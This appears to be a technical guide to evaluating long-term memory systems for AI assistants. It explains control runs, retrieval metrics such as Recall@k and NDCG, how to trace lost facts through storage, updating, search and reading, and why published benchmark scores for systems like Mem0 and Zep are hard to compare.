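Suppose the judge accepts 83% of a system's answers. People check 100 of the accepted answers and find 70 right, then check 100 of the rejected answers and find 11 right. The system's estimated accuracy is $0.83 \times 0.70 + 0.17 \times 0.11$, or about 60%. This estimate needs no assumption about how vague the system's mistakes are, because people marked the system's own answers.

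## Controls that show the score comes from memory

Suppose Maya's assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and people have confirmed the marks. The memory system may still have contributed little to that score. The reader could have got some answers by guessing and others from its training or from the last few sessions, which even a crude memory system would have kept. To check, the evaluator asks the same questions again with the same reader, prompt and judge, and changes only the information from past sessions that the reader receives.

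| Control run | What the reader receives | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Only the question | How many answers come from guessing or prior knowledge |
| Recent window | The newest sessions, at the same token cost as the memory system | Whether the system selects better than a rule of keeping the latest text |
| Full history | Every session | Whether the system improves on reading everything |
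| Evidence only | Just the sessions or turns that hold the evidence | Roughly the best this reader can do |

To build the recent-window control, the evaluator measures the average number of tokens the memory system passes to the reader model per question, then gives the reader model the same number of tokens from the newest sessions.

In the invented scores below, the memory system gets 70% on four different tests of 100 questions each.

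| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 58% | 5% | 5% |
| Recent window | 25% | 61% | 67% | 25% |
| **Memory system** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Full history | 62% | 72% | 85% | 70% |
| Evidence only | 90% | 76% | 90% | 73% |

Only test A clearly favours the memory system, which beats every cheaper or simpler alternative there, although the facts it loses still lower its score by about 20 points. Most of the questions in test B can be answered by guessing, so the evaluator should rewrite them. In test C, the recent window scores nearly as well as the memory system and the full history scores much better, so the system's only possible advantage is cost or speed. In test D, a perfect memory would add just three points, so either the reader is weak or some of the questions are faulty.

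One number can summarise this, the share of the available improvement that the system achieves:

$$g = \frac{A_{\text{system}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{evidence}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

The ratio is 65/85 (76%) in test A, 12/18 (67%) in test B and 96% in test D. The test B ratio means little because its denominator is so small that two more correct answers would raise it by 11 points.

### Answers that need no memory

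Facts about a private person are hard to guess. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini all 500 questions from the shorter version of LongMemEval without the history, and the model got 2.2% right. Even those correct answers may not have been guesses, because 30 of the questions have no answer in the history and a model can pass them by declining to answer.

Wang also added a control that few evaluators run, in which the reader gets about 5,000 tokens picked at random from the history. This tests whether text from the user helps even when it isn't chosen for relevance, for instance by revealing general interests. Accuracy was 3.2% with random text and 47.2% with passages chosen by search, so nearly all of the improvement came from finding relevant text. In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on LoCoMo, where token F1 was 21.1 when the reader got only the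 right session and 5.3 when it got only irrelevant ones.

Questions about real, public things are much easier to answer without a history. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, built a set of questions about research papers that an AI agent looks up over many steps. In a pilot that kept the real names, models with no memory scored between 0.70 and 0.85 out of 1. The researchers then replaced names, numbers and years with invented ones throughout the documents, questions and answers. Together with some repairs to their checking procedure, this brought the average score without memory down to 0.113, against 0.808 with all the relevant notes. (Their main text gives a gap of 0.85 to 0.95, but the detailed results in the appendix put it at 0.69.)

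An evaluator can also apply these controls to individual questions while building the test. In *Convomem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) kept a question only if several small models answered it correctly from the evidence, at least twice in a row, and failed without it. If the answer needed several conversations, they removed each one in turn and rejected the question if a model could still answer it. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed every check.

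Such filters can be too strict. Xu and colleagues also keep a question only if the notes score at least as well as the full set of documents. On every remaining question, the notes therefore beat or tie with reading everything, so their set can't settle which of the two is better.

### What the reader loses in a long history

In the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues that introduced LongMemEval, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence and 60.6% when given the full history of about 115,000 tokens. Both prompts contained the evidence, so the surrounding text caused the drop. Llama 3.1 70B dropped further, from 74.4% to 33.4%, and did worse on the full history than the 8B version.

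The evidence-only score depends on the prompt as well as the reader. With a prompt to take notes on the sessions before answering, GPT-4o's evidence-only score rose to 92.4% and its full-history score to 64.0%. Evaluators therefore have to use the same reading prompt in every condition.

In their 2024 trial of ChatGPT and Coze, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the short histories directly, and it answered 91.8% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT, using the same model and its own memory feature, answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze answered 33.0%. Since the model was the same and the histories were easy to read, most of the loss probably came from the products' memory. ChatGPT's memory has changed a lot since then, so these figures don't show how it performs now.

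Some later models handle a full history far better than GPT-4o did. GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% on LongMemEval in *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better when Hao and colleagues scattered the evidence through unrelated conversation than when they put it directly before the question. In *MINTEval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recalled single items from the full history with over 80% accuracy, well ahead of the retrieval and memory systems.

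The improvement is uneven, though. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.6% with LongMemEval's full history and 91.6% with their memory system. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has an interest in that result, but independent researchers have found the same pattern. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports that the strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 on the three-month histories of Memora, the test that penalises outdated facts. Genies had also spot-checked newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

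The full-history control is also useless if the model answering the questions misses facts that are in the history. Wang found that Claude Sonnet got 14.0% of 300 questions right with the full history, against 44.7% with a simple search. With the full history, it wrongly replied in 188 cases that the information wasn't in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the full history, getting 70% of 100 questions right, against 56% with the search. Beating a full-history score of 14% doesn't show much, so the evaluator should compare a memory system with the best of the simple alternatives.

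An odd control result needs explaining before anyone relies on it. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), a Mistral model scored 66.4% on LongMemEval with only the recent context and 19.2% with the full history, while a Qwen model scored 9.0% with only the recent context. LongMemEval scatters its evidence through the history, so a short recent window should miss much of it. Because Mistral scored so high with that window, researchers should check what it contained.

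### The first 150 conversations

Pakhomov and colleagues argue that most users don't need retrieval for a long time. They estimate that an hour of chat a day for four weeks produces only about 100,000 tokens. On their hardest questions, with histories of under 150 conversations, a model that read the full history was right 70–82% of the time, against 30–45% for the memory system Mem0. The gap was smaller for plain facts the user had stated, staying between 15 and 25 points. On those questions, the full-history model started at 94.7% and Mem0 at 77.5%.

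Pakhomov and colleagues based their limits, including the one at 150 conversations, on cost and delay rather than on where retrieval becomes more accurate. Even at 300 conversations, the full history was more accurate than retrieval, by about 84% to 61% on questions that needed one stated fact and 83% to 25% on those that needed six. At that length, a reply based on the full history took 23 seconds and cost eight or nine cents, while Mem0 took three to seven seconds and cost around a tenth of a cent.

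Mem0 was also the only retrieval system they tested. With GPT-4o mini, Wang's simple search scored about the same as the full history (47.2% and 49.8%), so a better search might have done better here too. Reading everything at once also isn't always the most accurate method. When Pakhomov and colleagues had a model extract relevant details from ten conversations at a time, accuracy at 300 conversations rose from 63.5% to 70.8% on questions that depended on one unstated connection, but fell from 65.5% to 57.7% on questions with two pieces of evidence.

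### How the ranking changed as histories grew

Spencer ran most of these controls at three points in the same users' histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers. The table gives overall accuracy for six invented users, with 108 questions at each point and three runs of each question.

| | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Recent window | about 50% | 42.9% | 66.4% |
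| Size-limited summary | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Store searched by meaning | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph store | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The layered system combines a graph store with a size-limited summary and a separate search for each question.

Spencer's abstract reports the summary's fall from 96% to 72% alongside the graph store's rise to 90%, but the first is accuracy on the earliest facts and the second is accuracy on all questions. On the earliest facts, the graph store rose from 94.4% to 100%. On all questions, the summary fell only from 81% to 78%, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly have noticed that the summary was losing old facts.

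The full-history run confirms that the summary's size limit caused the loss. In that run, 160 of 162 answers about early facts were correct, so the facts were still easy to find in the longer text. Searching by meaning also lost accuracy on early facts, falling from 88.9% to 70.4%, although the store had kept everything. Spencer attributes this to newer, similar records crowding out the old ones in the search results.

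With six users, the reversal could still be partly luck. Between weeks three and nine, the graph store gained an average of 17.3 points relative to the summary, with gains for five users and no change for one. If each user's change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of an average shift at least this large in either direction would be 0.063. When a second judge, DeepSeek v3.2, re-marked all the answers, the graph store gained for all six users and the probability fell to 0.031. This is the lowest probability possible with six users, because only 2 of the $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations of directions (all gains or all losses) are this extreme.

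Whether the layered system beats the full history depends on the judge. At week nine, the original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the layered system at 93.2% and the full history at 88.9%, while DeepSeek marked 260 of 324 answers correct for the layered system and 272 for the full history. On 14 other users with short histories, the full history scored 97.9% and the layered system 96.8%. For those users, a window of recent text that averaged as many tokens as the layered system scored 73.0%, so what the layered system passed to the reader was far more useful than the same amount of recent text.

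The layered system used about 1,800 tokens per question on the short histories and 48% more by week nine, which was still roughly half of what the full history needed. The summary stayed at about 1,180 tokens throughout, but only by losing facts. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the memories. The amounts are also very small, since the longest full history was only about 5,200 tokens.

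The layered system also rarely answered that it didn't know. Of its 132 errors over the three checkpoints, eight were refusals and 124 (93.9%) were specific wrong answers. The store that was searched by meaning made 263 errors, including 98 refusals. Maya could at least tell that a refusal hadn't answered her question. The layered system still gave specific wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions, 12.8% against 17.0%, although this difference almost vanished with the second judge. A program classified the errors by looking for phrases such as "don't know", so these counts are approximate.

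Six generated users are too few to establish when such a reversal would happen in practice. Four were of one type and two of another, and users of the same type shared an outline of work-related facts. A real product could use a summary many times larger, which would probably delay the loss by months. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a size-limited memory will eventually lose old facts, but the nine-week figure depends on the experiment's settings.

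### If the whole history fits in the prompt

Penfield Labs objects that the histories in LongMemEval's shorter version fit in the context windows of most current models, which accept between 200,000 and a million tokens. A high score may therefore show only that the model can read a long text.

The objection is a good reason to run the full-history control, but it doesn't make the test worthless, because a history that fits in the window can still be hard to use. In Penfield Labs' own example, the company Mastra measured 60.2% for GPT-4o with the full history, which just fitted in the window, and 84.2% with Mastra's memory system. The objection is stronger for a more capable model. GPT-5-mini scores 82.4% with the full history, so a memory system built on it has little room to improve accuracy.

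Such a system could still be cheaper or faster. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared GPT-5-mini reading the full history with a system based on Mem0, which scored only 49.0%. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, their prices give these costs in cents for $N$ questions:

$$C_{\text{full}} = 2.65 + 0.36\,(N-1), \qquad C_{\text{memory}} = 4.37 + 0.13\,N.$$

Reading the full history is cheap after the first question because providers give a 90% discount on text they have recently processed. The memory system's cost comes mainly at the start, when it extracts and stores the facts, and it becomes cheaper than reading the full history at about the tenth question.

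That comparison counts right and wrong answers equally. Dividing each cost by accuracy gives the cost per correct answer, and by that measure the memory system needs more than 35 questions to break even. Their formula also assumes that the discount always applies. Maya's sessions are days apart, so the provider would probably charge full price for her history each time. The memory system would then be cheaper from the second question, and cheaper per correct answer from the fourth. Evaluators who want to justify a memory system by its cost should therefore measure that cost with sessions spaced as they are in actual use.

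## Retrieval-augmented question answering and finding where a fact was lost

Control runs can show that a memory system scores 20 points lower than its reader model would with the right evidence, but not which step caused the gap. If Maya's assistant wrongly says she has no allergies, the system may never have saved the allergy, a later update may have deleted it, the search may have missed it, or the reader model may have failed to use it. Each fault needs a different repair. Retrieval-augmented question answering is a good place to start because the evaluator can inspect the search results separately from the answer.

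### Scoring the search

Suppose Maya asks how many cookbooks she has bought this year. She mentioned three purchases, each in a different session. The search returns five sessions, and two of them mention a purchase. Recall@5 is the share of the evidence that those five sessions contain:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence in the top } k}{\text{all pieces of evidence}} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

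Recall@k ignores the order of the results. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for evidence near the top. Let $rel_i$ be 1 if the item at rank $i$ is evidence and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of a perfect ranking}}.$$

A perfect ranking would put the three sessions at ranks 1 to 3, for a DCG of $1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13$. If the two sessions the search found are at ranks 2 and 5, the DCG is $0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02$ and NDCG@5 is 0.48. If they were at ranks 1 and 2, NDCG@5 would be 0.77. In both cases, Recall@5 is 0.67 and the reader will probably answer "two".

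Average recall therefore overstates how well a search works on questions like this one. If the search finds each piece of evidence 90% of the time, and the three pieces are independent, it finds all three only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. For six pieces, the most that any LongMemEval question needs, this falls to 53%. Real misses are seldom independent. With an average recall of 90% over three pieces, the share of questions with complete evidence could be as low as 70%, if the search never misses more than one piece per question, or as high as 90%, if it misses all three whenever it misses any. The evaluator should report the share of questions with complete evidence as well as Recall@k.

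### Why a test on documents isn't enough

Developers often test the same kind of pipeline on documents such as product manuals. These tests show whether the search can match a question to a passage with different wording and whether the reader answers only from the passages it receives, both of which Maya's assistant needs to do.

But a memory system usually writes its own records, unlike a system that searches an existing manual, so it can leave out the allergy before any search takes place. Manuals also seldom change. Shi and colleagues point out that the misleading record in a user's memory can be one that used to be true, and not just an irrelevant passage. A search for Maya's home should rate both "lives in Leeds" and "lives in Porto" as highly relevant. A memory system also has to work out whom each fact is about, which isn't necessary with a product manual. Maya's history might mention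 that her brother can't eat shellfish, and the system could mistakenly save that as her own allergy.

Shi and colleagues measured the store, the search and the answers separately on their 800 questions about changed facts. Mem0's store held both the old and the current value in 0.7% of cases. InsideOut, which condenses conversations into a profile, held both every time, but its search returned evidence for the version in question only 24% of the time. Mem0 answered 18.8% of the questions correctly and InsideOut 11.7%. These final scores don't show that Mem0's most obvious problem was in its store and InsideOut's was in its search. A test on manuals could have exposed a weak search, but not a store that discards old values.

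### One question from miss to recovery

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) follows a single LongMemEval question through a retrieval system. On 30 May 2023, the user asks, "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer is three: a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. The history has 45 sessions and about 78,000 words, and the evidence is in three sessions from 20 to 22 May.

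A baseline system searched by meaning and gave the ten highest-ranked sessions to the reader model. None of the three evidence sessions was among them, so Recall@10 was zero. The reader model answered that there were no recorded doctor visits, which was wrong but reasonable given the sessions it had received. A keyword search also missed all three evidence sessions.

The full system also ran a broader search by meaning, which added all three evidence sessions to the pool of candidates. Another model then read each candidate together with the question and ranked them. The system kept the baseline's ten sessions and added six, with the evidence in places 13, 15 and 16. A program listed nine phrases that might refer to doctor visits, including one about renewing a passport. The reader, Claude Opus, named Dr. Smith, Dr. Patel and Dr. Lee. It counted Dr. Patel, who was mentioned in two sessions,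 only once, left out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering, and answered "three".

Recall had risen from 0 to 1, but NDCG@16 was only 0.36 because the evidence ranked near the bottom. The low ranks did not affect the answer here because the reader received all sixteen sessions. With a limit of twelve sessions, the answer would have been wrong again.

The broader search rarely made this much difference. Across the whole test, only ten evidence sessions reached the reader through it alone, three of them for this question. The candidate pool contained all the evidence for 468 of the 470 answerable questions, and the final selection of up to sixteen sessions kept all of it for 462. Chanhnourack developed the system on these same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

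### What to store and what to index

That system stores whole sessions. Wu and colleagues compared several alternatives on the longer version of LongMemEval. They distinguish the record, which the reader receives, from the key, which the search compares with the question. A record can be a session or a round, which is one user message and its reply. The key can be the user's side of the record, alone or with extracted facts added.

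| Record | Key | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 5 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Its own text | 58.2% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Round | Text and facts | 64.4% | 78.4% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Session | Its own text | 70.6% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Session | Text and facts | 73.2% | 86.2% | 71.4% | 70.0% |

Adding facts to the key raised recall in all four comparisons, by 6.5 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues give the gain as 9.4%, which is relative to the starting recall. A long chat about flights that mentions peanuts once is easier to find if its key also includes "allergic to peanuts", and the reader still gets the original words. Giving the reader only extracted facts or summaries lowered overall accuracy, because details went missing. Extracted facts did help with questions that combine several sessions, perhaps because they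 put the same kind of information into the same short form.

Better recall did not always produce better answers. When each record was a session and its search key included facts, retrieving ten results instead of five raised recall by 13 points. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 53.0% to 49.0%. Extra text distracts the model reading it, especially a weak one. Even when GPT-4o was given only the evidence, the record format and reading prompt together changed its accuracy by up to 10 points.

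Wu and colleagues recommend rounds over sessions, based on a comparison at equal amounts of retrieved text. In the table, five sessions beat five rounds partly because they contain much more text. In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage on LoCoMo by giving the reader the same number of distinct turns in every condition. Indexing neighbouring turns together found more of the evidence than indexing single turns, and windows of two turns found the most. Hao and colleagues likewise got much better results from whole sessions than from single turns. A single turn is probably too small a record in most cases, but the best larger size depends on the reader and how much text it can handle.

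If Maya asks, "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?", searching by similarity of meaning won't identify the right weekend. Wu and colleagues had a model convert phrases like "last weekend" into a range of dates and then searched only within that range. When GPT-4o did the conversion, recall on questions about time improved by an average of 11.3% for rounds and 6.8% for sessions, in relative terms. Most of the gain for rounds came from one of four comparisons, in which Recall@10 rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. Llama 3.1 8B often invented dates or missed them, so a weak model can undo the benefit.

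### Does the search matter more than the writing?

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of writing records with three ways of searching them. They tested all nine combinations on LoCoMo's usual 1,540 questions. GPT-5-mini answered each question using five retrieved records.

| Records | Search by meaning | Keyword search | Both, reranked by GPT-5.2 |
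|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| **Average** | **73.4%** | **57.1%** | **77.2%** |

Average scores differ by up to 20 points between search methods. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the writing method at only 3 to 8 points and conclude that developers should concentrate on search. Raw chunks, which need no language-model processing to write, did best with two of the three search methods.

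Their figures support a weaker conclusion. With keyword search, the best and worst ways of writing to memory differ by 13 points, which is outside their stated range. Most of the 20-point gap also comes from how badly keyword search did on its own. The other two search methods differ by 3.8 points on average, but raw chunks beat summaries by 7.8 points with either of them. A developer who already searches summaries by meaning would therefore gain more by storing the raw text than by adding a reranker.

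Yuan and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. They attribute wrong answers on 11% to 46% of all questions to retrieval, depending on the combination. On only 4% to 8% did the reader have at least one relevant record and still answer wrongly. But their retrieval category includes cases where the store never contained the necessary detail. With the best search, retrieval failures affected 11.4% of questions for raw chunks, 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. Since storing raw chunks loses nothing, at least part of the increase probably comes from detail that the other two methods discarded.

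### Evidence that systems lose facts in the writing

Chen and colleagues checked the writing directly in HaluMem. They simulated 20 users and marked about 15,000 facts that a system ought to save. After each session with marked facts, they compared the system's new records with that list. Extraction recall is the share of the marked facts that the system saved correctly. These are the results for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user:

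| System | Extraction recall | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Zep | Not measurable | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |

When Chen and colleagues first published the test in 2025, every system they tested had an extraction recall below 60% and made fewer than 50% of updates correctly. MemOS, which they added in the January 2026 revision, exceeds both figures. Chen and some of the same colleagues also helped develop MemOS, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the test.

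MemOS achieved its high recall partly by saving about 72,000 records, nearly five for every marked fact. It also saved 55% of the false details that the simulated assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed, compared with 19% for Memobase. An evaluation that measures only extraction recall will favour a system that saves everything said in the conversation.

The update scores include failures from other steps. A system that never saved Maya's address in Leeds has nothing to update when she moves, and most of the failed updates were missing rather than wrong. Chen and colleagues checked updates by searching the store for the ten most relevant records, so they would count an update as missing if the system had saved it but their search didn't find it.

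Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MemAudit*, avoid this problem by scoring the store before anyone searches it or asks a question. They list the pieces of evidence that future questions will need, and score a store $X$ by how much of that evidence its records cover:

$$F(X) = \sum_{r} w_r \min\Bigl(1, \sum_{u \in X} a_{ur}\Bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{F(X)}{\text{highest possible } F \text{ within the same budget}}.$$

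Here $w_r$ is the importance of evidence $r$, and $a_{ur}$, between 0 and 1, is how fully record $u$ covers it. The minimum prevents repeated information from raising a store's score. The budget limits the length of the store, and an exact search over all permitted combinations of records finds the best one.

Suppose Maya's store can hold ten words and future questions will be about her allergy, her present city and her former city, all equally important. The best store contains "Allergic to peanuts" and "Moved from Leeds to Porto in May", which cover all three in ten words. A store with "Allergic to peanuts" and "Lives in Leeds" covers only the allergy and the former city, so its $\rho$ is 2/3.

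Bhargava and Barrento scored three real systems on 87 LongMemEval examples. They cut each system's store to 100 words, once by keeping the records that seemed most important and once by choosing the best possible subset. Mem0 scored 0.43 with the first method and 0.89 with the second, so it had stored most of the useful evidence, but selecting records by apparent importance discarded about half of it. Letta scored 0.73 and 0.77. A-Mem's full notes scored zero only because none fitted into 100 words.

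None of these systems was designed for such a tight budget, and all of them received only the sessions that contained the evidence. They did not have to pick out a fact from dozens of unrelated chats, which may be why Mem0 does so much better here than in HaluMem. In a separate set of synthetic examples, Bhargava and Barrento removed every record that marks an old fact as replaced or deleted. Even the best possible store then reached only 52% to 82% of the full optimum, depending on the budget.

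Another way to remove search from the test is to give the reader model the entire store. Huang and colleagues did this with seven systems on LoCoMo questions that need a single piece of evidence. All seven stores led to worse answers than the original conversation, so a perfect search would not have closed the gap. Some records lacked the necessary detail, while others may have kept two statements but lost the connection between them.

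Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, reached a rather different result with a similar method. (Their test, originally called MEMPROBE, is unrelated to Bhargava and Barrento's despite the shared name.) They gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or a formative experience. An assistant helped the users with ordinary tasks, and a model then tried to reconstruct the characteristics from what the memory system had stored. Even an assistant with no memory completed 99.9% of the tasks, so task success revealed nothing about memory. The reconstruction scores, out of 1, were more informative:

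| Store | Reading the whole store | Reading the top five records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw turns | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem's notes | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The model reached only 0.62 even with the raw turns, which contain everything the user said. The remaining errors therefore come from characteristics that the user never revealed or that the model couldn't infer from the text, not from writing memories. Relative to that 0.62, A-Mem and Mem0 lost about 0.01 when writing memories and 0.07 to 0.14 when searching them.

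The disagreement with Chen and colleagues probably comes from what each test measures. A preference for blunt feedback can show up in many conversations, so a system has many chances to record it. HaluMem counts individual facts, which may come up only once. Ma and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, because one-off experiences were much harder to reconstruct from whole stores (0.42 to 0.45) than preferences about how the assistant should help (0.76 to 0.77). Better search should help most with a user's general preferences. If a system fails to recall an allergy mentioned once in January, the evaluator should first check whether the system saved it correctly.

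### Assigning a cause to each wrong answer

*EvalMem* checks three things for every question: whether the necessary fact is in the store, whether the system's own search returned it, and whether the answering model can answer when given clean evidence. If the fact is missing from the store, *EvalMem* doesn't count the failure to find it as a search error, though a wrong answer can still have several causes.

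Across seven systems on LoCoMo, retrieval faults contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, writing faults on 7.7% and reader faults on 6.5%. Retrieval also did worst on LongMemEval and on a third set in which each system held its own conversations with a simulated user. However, the 22.1% includes cases where the search found the evidence but ranked it below fifth place or surrounded it with too much irrelevant text. The search missed a stored fact altogether on 12.0% of questions, which is still more than the figure for writing faults, but by a much smaller margin.

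The researchers also rebuilt the index from each system's existing records, adding tags and likely questions, and average accuracy on LoCoMo rose by 2.5 points. Returning more records worked less well. Going from 10 records to 20 meant the search missed fewer facts, but the share of questions for which it returned too much irrelevant text rose from 5.5% to 12.5%. Accuracy peaked at eight to ten records.

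Searching the store with the question alone missed 29.8% of the facts it contained, and an evaluator who relied on that search would have wrongly concluded that the system had failed to write them. When the researchers added the text of the evidence to the query and searched repeatedly with different queries, the share of missed facts fell to 4.4%. For Maya's allergy, the evaluator should therefore search for "peanuts", "nut allergy" and the words she used on 12 January, as well as "What can't I eat?"

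Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, try to find the exact operation that caused a failure. Their software records each step a memory system takes, with its input and output. They attribute the failure to the earliest faulty step whose correction would lead to the right answer, assuming every later step works properly. Suppose Maya's system correctly saves Porto as her home in May but merges two records in June and ends up with Leeds. When she asks where she lives, the search returns "Leeds" and the reader repeats it. The search and the reader both worked correctly, so the fault is in the merge.

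People can apply this definition, but automating it is difficult. Deng and colleagues had annotators identify the faulty step in 160 real failures, then tested whether an AI agent could find it. With GPT-5.4, the agent named the right step in 38% of cases and the right type of error in 54%. A variant that searched the log by keyword found the right step in 46%, and a model that made a single pass over the log found it in 19%. The main version used about 1.9 million tokens per failure. Automatic diagnoses still need a person to check them, but the main version's were good enough to guide prompt changes that raised the systems' accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

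### An order of checks

Before looking for a fault in the memory system, the evaluator should confirm that the answer is wrong and that the history contains the fact. The evaluator then runs four checks in order.

To check whether a fact is in the store, the evaluator searches the store using the wording of the evidence and reads the likely records. Saving a copy of the store after every session lets the evaluator distinguish a fact the system never wrote from one it later deleted.

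**Is the stored version current?** Finding "Porto" isn't enough if "Leeds" is there too and nothing marks it as old.

**Did the search return the fact?** The evaluator needs the exact text that the reader received, because some systems trim or reorder the results before passing them on. If the question needs several facts, that text must contain all of them.

If the reader model was given the fact and still answered wrongly, the evaluator asks the question again with only the evidence in the prompt. A correct answer suggests that the surrounding text interfered the first time, while another wrong answer suggests that the model can't do the reasoning.

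Suppose that an evaluator applies these checks to 1,000 questions, each with an answer in the history, and gets these invented results:

| Check | Share that pass | Questions left | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the store | 0.95 | 950 | 50 |
| Current | 0.90 | 855 | 95 |
| Retrieved | 0.90 | 770 | 85 |
| Used correctly | 0.90 | 693 | 77 |

The store holds the current fact for about 85% of the questions, and the whole chain succeeds for

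$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.69.$$

Nearly a third of the answers are wrong, even though no single step looks bad by itself. The rates can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each rate covers only the questions that passed the previous check.

The last column is a poor guide to which step to fix, because later steps receive fewer questions. Perfecting either updating or the reader would raise the overall score to 77%, even though updating loses 95 questions and the reader loses only 77. Perfecting storage would raise it only to 73%. In general, perfecting a step that succeeds at rate $r$ divides the overall score by $r$, provided that the questions it no longer loses succeed in the later steps at the same rate as the others.

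The evaluator should also run the checks on a sample of right answers. When Chen and colleagues lengthened their histories to a million tokens with irrelevant dialogue, Mem0 saved only 3.2% of the marked facts but still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. It probably guessed some answers and rightly declined to answer other questions.

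## Comparing systems fairly

Someone choosing a memory system for Maya's assistant in 2026 could find conflicting LongMemEval scores for Mem0 and Zep. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Mem0 beats Zep by 94.4% to 71.2%, while Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports that the two are practically level at 90.4% and 90.2%.

Zep published the 71.2% result in January 2025, with GPT-4o writing the answers, according to a table by its competitor supermemory (2026). For the 90.2%, Zep used the newer GPT-5.4 both to answer and to judge, according to ContextStream's *Context that holds up. Results you can inspect* (2026). Mem0 warns that no two numbers on its leaderboard come from the same models, judge and retrieval settings.

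### Why scores on one test differ

ContextStream, which also sells a memory system, changed only the reader model on half of LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval. The score was 94.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.6% with Claude Opus 5.5. The amount of retrieved text also affects the score. Zep's published LoCoMo results, collected by Mem0, range from 62% to 83% depending on the retrieval setting.

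The marking method can change a score just as much. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark the same set of LoCoMo answers in two ways. The pass rate was 78.25% when the judge was given only the reference answer, and 90.91% when it first checked the reference answer against the whole conversation. Yadav prefers the second method, but nobody has checked against human markers which is more accurate.

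Results can also depend on which part of the response is scored. Chanhnourack found that a change to one system raised token F1 on LoCoMo by 2.0 points when the program scored the whole response, but the gain disappeared when it scored only the final answer line.

Scores can also differ in less obvious ways, such as how they are averaged and which version of the data they use. Mastra's 94.87% on LongMemEval is an average of category scores, so the 30 preference questions count as much as the 133 multi-session ones. Chanhnourack recounted the answers and got 468 correct out of 500, or 93.6%. The reported score for another system, agentmemory, is 481 out of 500, but according to its run log, the test used a version of the data that contains only the evidence sessions, about two per question instead of 40 to 60.

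Researchers then copy such scores into new tables. *EnSIMem* (2026) lists Zep at 61.6% on LoCoMo, a figure it took from another paper, which had taken it from earlier work. *MGMem* (2026) puts quoted scores beside its own but labels them and doesn't rank them against its results, which is safer.

### Mem0 and Zep on LoCoMo

Mem0's developers reported in *Mem0* (April 2025) that their system beat every existing one on LoCoMo, with a 26% improvement over OpenAI's memory. That is a relative improvement, since Mem0 scored 66.9% and OpenAI's memory scored 52.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points. They reported a score of 65.99% for Zep.

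Zep disputed this in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*. According to Zep, Mem0 had assigned the user role to both speakers, so Zep's software probably treated them as one person whose identity changed with every message. Zep said Mem0 had also put dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. Zep also complained that Mem0 ran searches one after another, which affects speed rather than accuracy.

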